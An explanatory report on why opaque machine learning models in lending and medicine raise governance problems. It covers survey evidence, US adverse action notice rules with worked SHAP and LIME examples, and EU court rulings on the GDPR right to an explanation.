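# Hard-to-understand AI in business and medicine: why opacity became a governance issue and what explanations can do

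## What makes general AI methods hard to understand, and why that is called a governance problem

Banks, insurers and hospitals use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which patient needs attention first. Older software followed rules that people wrote, but a machine learning program works out a rule, called a model, from past cases. A model can be accurate even if the people who use it, check it or live with its results cannot tell why it gave a particular output, a problem called opacity. A model is called a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works. Regulators treat opacity as a governance problem because many of the duties around such decisions assume that somebody can give reasons for them.

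### A score anyone can check and a model nobody can read

Suppose a lender uses this invented score:

- a missed payment in the past year: 2 points
- debts above 40% of yearly income: 1 point
- less than a year in the current job: 1 point

The lender refuses anyone with three or more points. An applicant with a missed payment and heavy debts can add up her three points, notice if the lender has her job history wrong, and see that paying down her debts would lower her score to two. A judge could do the same sum, and a nurse could add up a similar score based on age, temperature and breathing rate.

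Gradient boosting does the same job differently. Its building block is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The program fits one small tree, which predicts badly, then fits a second tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of its output to the first, and carries on for several hundred rounds. The finished score for an applicant x is

F(x) = c + η × [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₅₀₀(x)]

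where c is a starting value, each h is one tree, and η is a small number such as 0.1 that keeps any single tree from counting for too much. Each tree is readable on its own. But if every tree is four questions deep, one applicant's score rests on 2,000 answers, and her income may turn up in hundreds of the questions, at a different threshold each time and in combination with different facts about her. No line in the model corresponds to "heavy debts: one point".

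Neural networks are even less like the points score. They pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function to the result at each layer, and large ones have millions or billions of weights. Language models also produce text piece by piece, choosing at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*.

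Hard-to-understand methods are in ordinary use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses they reported. Transformers, the family of neural networks behind language models, came next with 10%.

People apply these general-purpose methods in many fields with little change. A boosting program takes a table of numbers and a column of outcomes, and it runs the same way whether the table holds account balances or blood pressures. This generality is convenient, but it is also why the methods do not give reasons for their results. A loan officer thinks about steady income and a doctor about organs and diseases, while the fitting procedure selects only for low error on past cases. It can use any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not the field has a name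 for it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites image models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and the form of the model

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, and much of the later literature starts from her division. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps a model to itself to protect a product or avoid scrutiny. The second is the audience's lack of technical skill, since reading code and models is specialist work. The third is the scale and form of the model, which remain a problem even for an expert with full access. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on medical AI, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch", because the mathematics runs over far more dimensions at once than human reasoning does.

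The division matters because each source of opacity calls for a different response. For lack of skill, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent experts who can advise the people affected. For the form of the model, it recommends simpler models, which may be less accurate. It offers little hope of reducing secrecy, because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) similarly argues that equipping a system to explain its outputs can help with lack of skill and with the form of the model, but that secrecy is hard to solve and some people would not want it solved.

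Many explanation techniques only require feeding inputs into a model and recording its outputs, so an outsider could in principle run one on a secret model. But the owner still decides whether to allow this. If the owner runs the technique and publishes the result, everyone else has to trust the owner's report.

Lack of skill and the form of the model also overlap as sources of opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), following Burrell, argues that someone competent to understand a system in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to work through. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. For example, a developer with the code and a week to study it can learn things about a boosted model that a rejected applicant could not.

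The opacity that firms complain of may come less from the mathematics than the phrase "black box" suggests. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used and 46% only a partial one, mainly because they had bought models from outside. About 100 firms completed the next survey in the series, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that only 24% of these firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. These figures are self-reported, but a better explanation technique would not do much for a bank whose supplier will not let it inspect the system.

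### Explaining a model, interpreting it, and testing it

Different authorities use "interpretability" and "explainability" in opposite senses. This report follows the definitions in a paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. Explainability is how far a person can receive an explanation of why the model produced that output. The points score has both properties, while a boosted model with 500 trees has, at best, explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note in a footnote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attaches "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability, so a demand for "explainable AI" can mean different things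 in different documents. Both properties come in degrees, and a supervisor asked whether a model has them will often have to answer "yes, to a certain extent".

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to read directly. Besides points scores, the usual examples are a single decision tree and the generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Even these models can be hard to understand if they are large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in about seven rules at a time, so a person could read every branch of a tree with four hundred branches without grasping the model as a whole.

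The alternative for a black box is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. Another technique, LIME, slightly alters one case many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

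Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. Using one in place of the other can easily lead to mistakes. For example, time in the current job may matter little across all applicants but still be the deciding factor in one refusal.

Any post hoc explanation of a black box may be unfaithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe what produced the output. The points score does not have this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several known failings of post hoc explanations, including that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. They also note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.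 This is probably the most serious failing, since it makes the others hard to detect.

Validation tests a model's outputs against real outcomes, ideally on data from somewhere else, and doesn't require seeing how the model works. A common measure is the AUC, which shows how well a model ranks cases by risk. In lending, it is the share of all possible pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. For example, if two defaulters had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three borrowers who repaid had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model would rank five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't show whether a model ranked cases well by relying on an irrelevant cue,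 such as snow in the background of a photo.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

| Who asks | What for | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The refused person | To contest the decision, or to do better next time | A short, true, local account in plain words |
| The user, such as a loan officer or doctor | To know when to rely on the output and when to overrule it | A local account, plus knowledge of where the model tends to fail |
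| The validator, who checks the model for the organisation | To find faults before they do harm | A global account, with the odd cases left in |
| The supervisor | To hold someone responsible | A global account, and records of who approved what |

One explanation will rarely serve all four. An applicant needs a plain sentence rather than a validator's file, but that sentence leaves out most of what the validator needs. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing requirements in finance do not distinguish between audiences. The Swiss supervisor FINMA has partly done so, by examining explainability more closely where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

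The table also shows why people call opacity a governance problem rather than leaving it to engineers. Each person listed has a right or duty that depends on knowing the reasons for a decision. People appealing a decision can't dispute reasons they haven't been given, and a doctor accountable for a treatment needs grounds for following or ignoring the machine. Model risk management, the procedures banks use to check, approve and monitor their models, also relies on somebody at the bank understanding the model.

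### What firms and clinicians say about opacity

The broadest recent evidence from finance is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), for which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. Asked about the risks of AI, 56% of 127 regulators picked "model opacity and lack of explainability", compared with 37% of 342 financial firms. This was the widest gap between the two groups on any risk. Far more firms picked privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%) than opacity. In a separate question, 79% of regulators called explainability and interpretability important or critical to their objectives.

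Opacity troubles the people who supervise models more than the people who run them. The Centre suggests that firms may care less about tracing a model's logic if its results are accurate. Yet an industry survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that financial institutions raise explainability with their regulators more often than any other topic. Both can be true if firms worry less about opacity itself than about being held accountable for it.

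Not all firms use explanation methods. Half of 340 firms told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that they did, and the rest did not or were unsure. The Bank of England's 2024 survey found a higher share, 81% of firms using AI, but it covered only UK regulated firms, so the two figures do not show a decline. At roundtables in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers told the Bank of England (2026) that checking a model by understanding its inner workings was no longer tenable for the more complex systems, and several wanted more weight on testing and monitoring.

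Clinicians express the demand more strongly, at least when asked directly in surveys. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a 2026 survey of about 440 doctors with intensive care experience, 64% totally agreed and another 23.1% rather agreed that AI results must always be comprehensible to the treating physician. An international survey from the same year, *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, found that 68.4% (349 people) would refuse a decision tool whose rule was not "transparently reproducible".

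Respondents can easily agree with sentences like these, so questions that make them rank their concerns are more informative. Opacity ranks lower on those questions. Of 171 respondents to a British survey, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 47% rated lack of explainability a high concern, against 70% for data security and 70% for legal liability. For health professionals in Wales, in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, the top obstacle was the lack of reassurance that the AI performed well in their own group of patients. When Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, asked 941 US academic physicians what would encourage them to use AI, 81.1% chose proof of its success in practice. Those answers date from 2023, before most doctors had much experience of language models.

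Some people see understanding and evidence as compatible. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at one US hospital group, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. The sample was small, and the answers reflect what clinicians expect of themselves. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of clinical prediction tools, found explanation techniques in 26% of the studies it covered, with no consistent improvement in performance or adoption.

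### The argument that the problem is the same everywhere

Much public discussion moves from one field to another as if nothing changed on the way. Legge (2026), introducing a video for Stanford's business school, describes a single "black box problem" that covers loan applications, hospital beds and job interviews. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Lenders, insurers and hospitals use the same general-purpose methods.
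2. Opacity belongs to the method, so it goes wherever the method goes.
3. People can properly trust a model only if they understand why it gives its outputs.
4. Therefore opacity poses the same governance problem in every field.

The first premise is largely true. The second holds for only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the scale and form of the model. The other two are secrecy, which depends on owners and contracts, and lack of skill, which depends on who is examining the model. The third premise conflates wanting to understand a model with wanting proof that it works, which the surveys distinguish.

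Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people in each field want explanations for the same purpose and have the same other ways of catching mistakes. That seems doubtful, because a bank that rejects an applicant will normally never learn whether she would have repaid, while a hospital can often find out what happened to a patient its model rated as low risk.

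## A refused loan in the United States: finding the reasons in a complex model

In the United States, much of a refused loan applicant's protection comes from the lender's duty to explain the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) imposes this duty. Congress passed the act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics. The lender gives its reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice, but if it used a boosted model, it first has to work out what those reasons were.

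### What the lender has to tell the applicant

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must be specific, so a lender can't just write that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low.

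The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the points that matter most for a complex model:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal factor because it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help.
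- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

The last point makes the duty less demanding than it sounds, because a lender can tell an applicant that her length of residence hurt her without telling her how long would have been enough.

The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender has to give the reasons for its own decision. A different statute requires disclosure of the "key factors" behind a credit bureau's score, but passing those on doesn't meet this duty.

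### Two circulars withdrawn, one duty left in place

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), usually called Circular 2022-03, covers lenders whose models are too complex for anyone to say why an applicant was refused. Under the circular, a lender may not use such a model if this means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own method is no defence. Drawing on court rulings and a Senate report, the agency gave two purposes for the duty to give reasons. Lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct an error or improve their credit. A false reason defeats the second purpose, since the applicant may spend a year paying down a card that had little to do with the refusal.

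The agency wrote in a footnote to the circular that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (2024), was about lenders giving vague reasons for credit decisions. Many lenders give their reasons by ticking boxes on a sample form, and the CFPB warned that ticking the nearest box doesn't comply if the real reason is something else. If a lender refuses an applicant because its model counted her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

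The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wanted guidance only where the guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

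The legal effect was small because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own, and most of their argument came directly from the regulation, which stayed in force. A lender that can't give accurate reasons still breaks the rule, as it did in 2022. The practical effect is probably larger, because lenders lost the worked examples and the explicit warning about validation, and the federal agency best placed to check their notices announced that it would check less. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the Act, and applicants can sue.

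### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits over it

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule issued in April 2026, removes the "effects test", also called disparate impact, from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice that looked neutral could still be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

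The amendments to Regulation B leave section 1002.9, which covers adverse action notices, unchanged. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a hostile account by the National Consumer Law Center, lists the notices among the provisions that survived.

Even so, the change matters for opaque models, because the effects test let people challenge a model by its results, without showing how it worked or what anyone intended. Under the new text, a claimant has to show intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex. That is hard to prove when nobody can understand the model, so the lender's stated reasons become more valuable as evidence. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), expects some lenders outside housing to experiment more with machine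 learning and unusual data. It adds that claims based on effects remain available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

Two pending lawsuits challenge the three changes, so neither puts the duty to give reasons at risk. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

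### What Colorado adds

Colorado has passed a law that covers credit, insurance, health care, housing and jobs. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the state's broader 2024 AI act on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a firm that uses an automated system to materially influence a lending decision to tell people so beforehand. If the decision goes against an applicant, the firm has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, version and developer and for the kinds and sources of data it used. She can also have wrong facts corrected, but not predictions or scores. She can request a review by a person "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must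 have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output.

A federal notice must give the reasons for the refusal but need not mention a machine. Colorado requires a disclosure describing the machine's role, though the statute as written doesn't require it to list the reasons. A lender can send one letter for both if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, which in practice means adding a few sentences. Colorado's attorney general must settle the details in rules by the day the law takes effect.

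### Sharing out the risk between the inputs

None of these laws prescribes a technique for finding the reasons. Many lenders use one derived from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 answer to a problem in game theory, which was how a group of players should divide their joint winnings if some contributed more than others. For a loan, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the amount by which her predicted risk exceeds some reference level.

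Suppose the model gives an applicant a 40% risk of default. She has high card use (U), a low income (I) and a short credit history (H). A reference applicant with none of these has a risk of 10%, so there are 30 percentage points to share out. The lender runs the model on every combination, using her own values for the facts listed and the reference values for the rest:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
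|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| U | 20% |
| I | 14% |
| H | 12% |
| U and I | 34% |
| U and H | 24% |
| I and H | 16% |
| All three | 40% |

The simplest method is to add each fact alone and see how much the risk rises. Card use adds 10 points, income 4 and history 2. These total 16 and leave 14 points unexplained, because the facts raise the risk more together than separately. Low income, for example, adds 4 points for someone with low card use and 14 points for someone with high card use.

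Shapley's solution is to add the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds:

| Order | U adds | I adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, I, H | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| U, H, I | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| I, U, H | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| I, H, U | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| H, U, I | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| H, I, U | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **16.7** | **9.7** | **3.7** |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to the full 30 points. The general formula for the share of input i is

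φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only the inputs in S come from the applicant. The sum runs over every such set. The part with factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For card use, the formula gives ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 20 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 24, or 16.7.

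Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adapts this method to machine learning. A model usually can't run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background applicants and averages the results. The number of combinations doubles with every input, from 8 for three inputs to over a billion for thirty, so one version of SHAP samples the combinations. Another uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the shares quickly, which is one reason SHAP suits boosted models.

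### From shares to a ranked list

To write the notice, the lender ranks the inputs that raised the risk and describes the largest in plain words. Here the list would be card balances too high for the limits, then income, then length of credit history. Including length of credit history is a matter of judgement, because it accounts for only 12% of the increase and the regulation requires *principal* reasons.

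Real models may have ten inputs that describe card balances in slightly different ways, so lenders group them under one reason. Grouping can change the order of the reasons. If five card inputs contribute 2 points each and income contributes 4, income ranks first among individual inputs, but card balances, with 10 points in total, rank first among groups.

The shares also explain her risk estimate, but she wants to know why she was refused. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Low card use would have reduced her risk to 16%, and an ordinary income would have reduced it to 24%. Either change would have got her the loan, although card use has a much larger share than income. With a long history, her risk would be 34%, and she would still be refused. If the limit were 15%, she would be refused even with low card use, although card use is by far the largest reason on the list. Unlike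 a Shapley share, a counterfactual explanation directly addresses what would have changed the decision.

### A different baseline gives different reasons

The reasons can change if the lender compares her with someone other than the 10% applicant. Suppose it chooses someone it only just approved, who has the same high card use, an ordinary income and a long history, and therefore a risk of 20%. That leaves 20 points to explain. Income adds 14 points if it comes before history and 16 if it comes after, an average of 15. History adds an average of 5. Card use was the main reason in the first comparison, but it adds nothing here because the two people don't differ on it, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

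This isn't just a quirk of SHAP. The commentary to Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score, and they use different baselines. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Take an invented points score in which more points are better:

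| | Card use | Income |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 15 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 14 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 28 |

The lender can lawfully rank either income or card use as the first reason for refusing her, depending on which applicants it compares her with. Compared with those who barely passed, she is 4 points short on card use and 10 short on income, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on card use and 13 short on income, so card use comes first.

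When a score adds up points for each factor, SHAP with the matching background group reproduces these shortfalls exactly, so it is a natural way to extend the accepted methods to models without points. The commentary also allows any other method that gives "substantially similar" results, but nobody can check this directly for a boosted model, because such a model lacks the separate factor scores that the accepted methods need.

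The barely approved group seems the better comparison for an applicant who wants to know what kept her from getting a loan. Comparing her with all applicants shows how she differs from the typical one, who may have been approved by a wide margin.

### Inputs that move together

Young applicants tend to have low incomes and short credit histories. To calculate how much income contributed to the model's result, SHAP in its common form gives the model combinations such as a low income with a long credit history, even if the lender has hardly ever seen such an applicant. The model still produces a number, but few or no similar past cases support it.

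The alternative is to fill the gaps with values that are realistic given what is already known about the applicant. Suppose low income and short history always occur together, so learning either fact about her reveals the other. Suppose also that this pair and high card use are both rare enough to leave the 10% and 20% figures almost unchanged. Income alone and history alone now both give 16%, and either one with card use gives 40%. The shares become 19.3 for card use and 5.3 each for income and history, whereas before, income's share was more than twice that of history.

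The realistic version also has a legal drawback. It can assign a share to an input that the model does not use, because that input is correlated with one it does use, but the commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors "actually scored in the system". The version with unrealistic combinations is therefore probably safer for a notice, since it assigns no share to an unused input.

But a dishonest lender can exploit unrealistic combinations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial cases that explanation methods generate. In one test, on a German credit dataset, the model decided by gender, but the explanations could point to a harmless input instead. A lender would have to do this on purpose, so it is mainly a problem for an examiner who relies on the lender's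 own SHAP report.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), runs the model on many altered copies of the applicant's data. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies that resemble her more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

The result depends on how quickly the weighting falls off with distance. If only the copies that differ from her in a single fact count, card use gets 24 points, income 16 and history 6, which add up to 46 although there are only 30 to explain. If all eight combinations count equally, the points are 16.5, 9.5 and 3.5, close to the Shapley shares. Both weightings rank the three facts in the same order in this small example, but they may not with many inputs and a random sample of copies.

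### How the tools perform in tests

The most relevant test for lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They tested tools from seven technology companies, alongside open-source methods including SHAP and LIME, on models that predict credit card default. They checked whether each tool identified inputs that mattered to the model's decision, whether different tools agreed, and whether the output would help a lender comply with the law. Some tools reliably identified relevant inputs, even for complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best at everything. The study is good evidence that a lender can produce sound reasons from a black-box model, but buying a tool doesn't guarantee them.

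The CFPB's examiners found this problem in credit card models with more than a thousand inputs. In a January 2025 issue of *Supervisory Highlights*, its bulletin on examination findings, the agency described these models and directed lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick reasons. It withdrew the circulars four months later.

Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often explanation methods contradict each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of which contained German loan applications. Their measures included how many top inputs two methods shared, whether the methods ranked them in the same order, and whether they agreed on the direction of each effect. The methods often disagreed. The team also interviewed data scientists, who often relied on rules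 of thumb to settle these conflicts, such as trusting a favourite method. If a lender's data scientists did the same, the first reason a refused applicant reads could depend on which method they prefer.

The methods can give different results without any of them being wrong, since they may correspond to different questions, as the two baselines do. "The model's reasons" is therefore an incomplete phrase until someone specifies the method and the comparison.

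Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied models of credit card default and found that the consistency of SHAP's results depended on how important the variable was. This is awkward for a notice limited to four reasons, because a small change in the ranking can add or remove a reason.

### What attributions cannot establish

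Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It applies to any method, such as SHAP, that meets two conditions. The inputs' shares must add up to the difference from the baseline, and when models are added together, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate models. For flexible enough model types, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behavior, including whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the output.

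Even in a model with one input, an attribution doesn't show whether a particular change would lower an applicant's risk. Suppose the reference applicant uses 20% of her card limit and has a risk of 10%, while the refused applicant uses 80% and has a risk of 40%. Card use is the only input, so it gets all 30 points of the difference. Two models could agree on both applicants but give different risks at 70% card use, such as 35% and 45%. Paying her balance down to 70% of the limit would then lower the refused applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second, although both attribute 30 points to card use.

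The theorem shows that SHAP can mislead with flexible models, but not that it always does. A lender can prevent this particular problem by forcing the model never to lower its risk estimate as card use rises. Readable credit models remove the need for an attribution altogether. For black boxes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. A lender that wants to know whether lower card use would help an applicant can enter a lower number and rerun the model.

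### What a notice can truthfully claim

| Possible statement to the applicant | Can the lender stand behind it? |
|---|---|
| "We considered your income." | Yes, from the list of inputs |
| "Compared with people we narrowly approved, your income raised your estimated risk the most." | Yes, if it has tested the method on this model |
| "With a higher income you would have got the loan." | Only if it has rerun the model with that income |
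| "Your income makes you likely to default." | No, because the shares describe the model and not what causes people to default |

An ordinary notice contains less information than any of these sentences. It lists a few factors under a heading such as "principal reasons" but omits the comparison group used to rank them. Regulation B permits this omission, even though the choice of group can change which reason comes first and naming the group would take only half a sentence.

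To help make the short list of reasons accurate, the lender can choose the method and the comparison group before it sees any applications, so that nobody picks more comfortable reasons afterwards. It can replace each listed input with its reference value and check that this lowers the predicted risk more than replacing an unlisted input does. It can also repeat the ranking with another background sample and flag applicants whose first reason changes. The applicant can do none of this without access to the model. She can tell if the lender has her income wrong, but she can't tell whether her income was the reason for the refusal.

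## A refused phone contract in Austria: the European right to an explanation

American lenders must give a refused applicant a short list of reasons. European law gives people a broader right, which covers many kinds of automated decision and can bind a firm that only calculates a score for someone else to use. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered the question in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

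### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because the logic was a trade secret.

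According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Neither statement explained why the operator had refused her a contract.

An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR, and that ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had given CK no new information since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the firm still had to tell her. The expert said the firm had to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the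 firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores were other people's, and the firm regarded its method as secret, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much an explanation has to contain.

### When the score is itself the decision

Dun & Bradstreet could also have argued that the operator made the decision to refuse the contract. The right in Article 15(1)(h) concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU was already considering whether a credit score could count as such a decision, and it suspended CK's case until it had ruled.

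The earlier case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to remove entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to list the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

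The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Any other reading would have left a gap in protection. The agency would not have had to give an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it generally doesn't know how the agency reached the score.

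The ruling also brought such scores under Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits purely automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Having an employee sign each refusal probably wouldn't exempt a bank from these rules if staff still followed the score in nearly every case. A bank whose staff often overruled the score would have a better argument.

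### What counts as an explanation

In CK's case the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if the process is complex, the firm has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which data it used. The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their other GDPR rights to put their point of view and contest an automated decision, and CK can't do either properly without knowing the reasons.

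Sending CK a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This considerably weakens the expert's list, which centred on the formula. The Court suggested that the firm might instead tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, and left the Vienna court to judge whether that would be enough.

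National courts had disagreed about what an explanation should cover. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required only the weights a system uses across all cases. This is a global explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a right to have one's own result explained.

The words "actually applied" matter because of the good score. The Court said that if the firm had produced a different profile for the operator, CK was entitled to see it and to have the difference explained. A firm therefore can't meet its obligation by explaining a calculation it didn't use. The Court did not discuss explanation techniques, but its wording gives applicants a reason to object to methods such as LIME, which only approximate the procedure that produced the refusal.

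### Trade secrecy as a defence

Austrian law allowed firms, as a rule, to refuse access to personal data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A firm that considers its information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the neighbouring scores the expert wanted.

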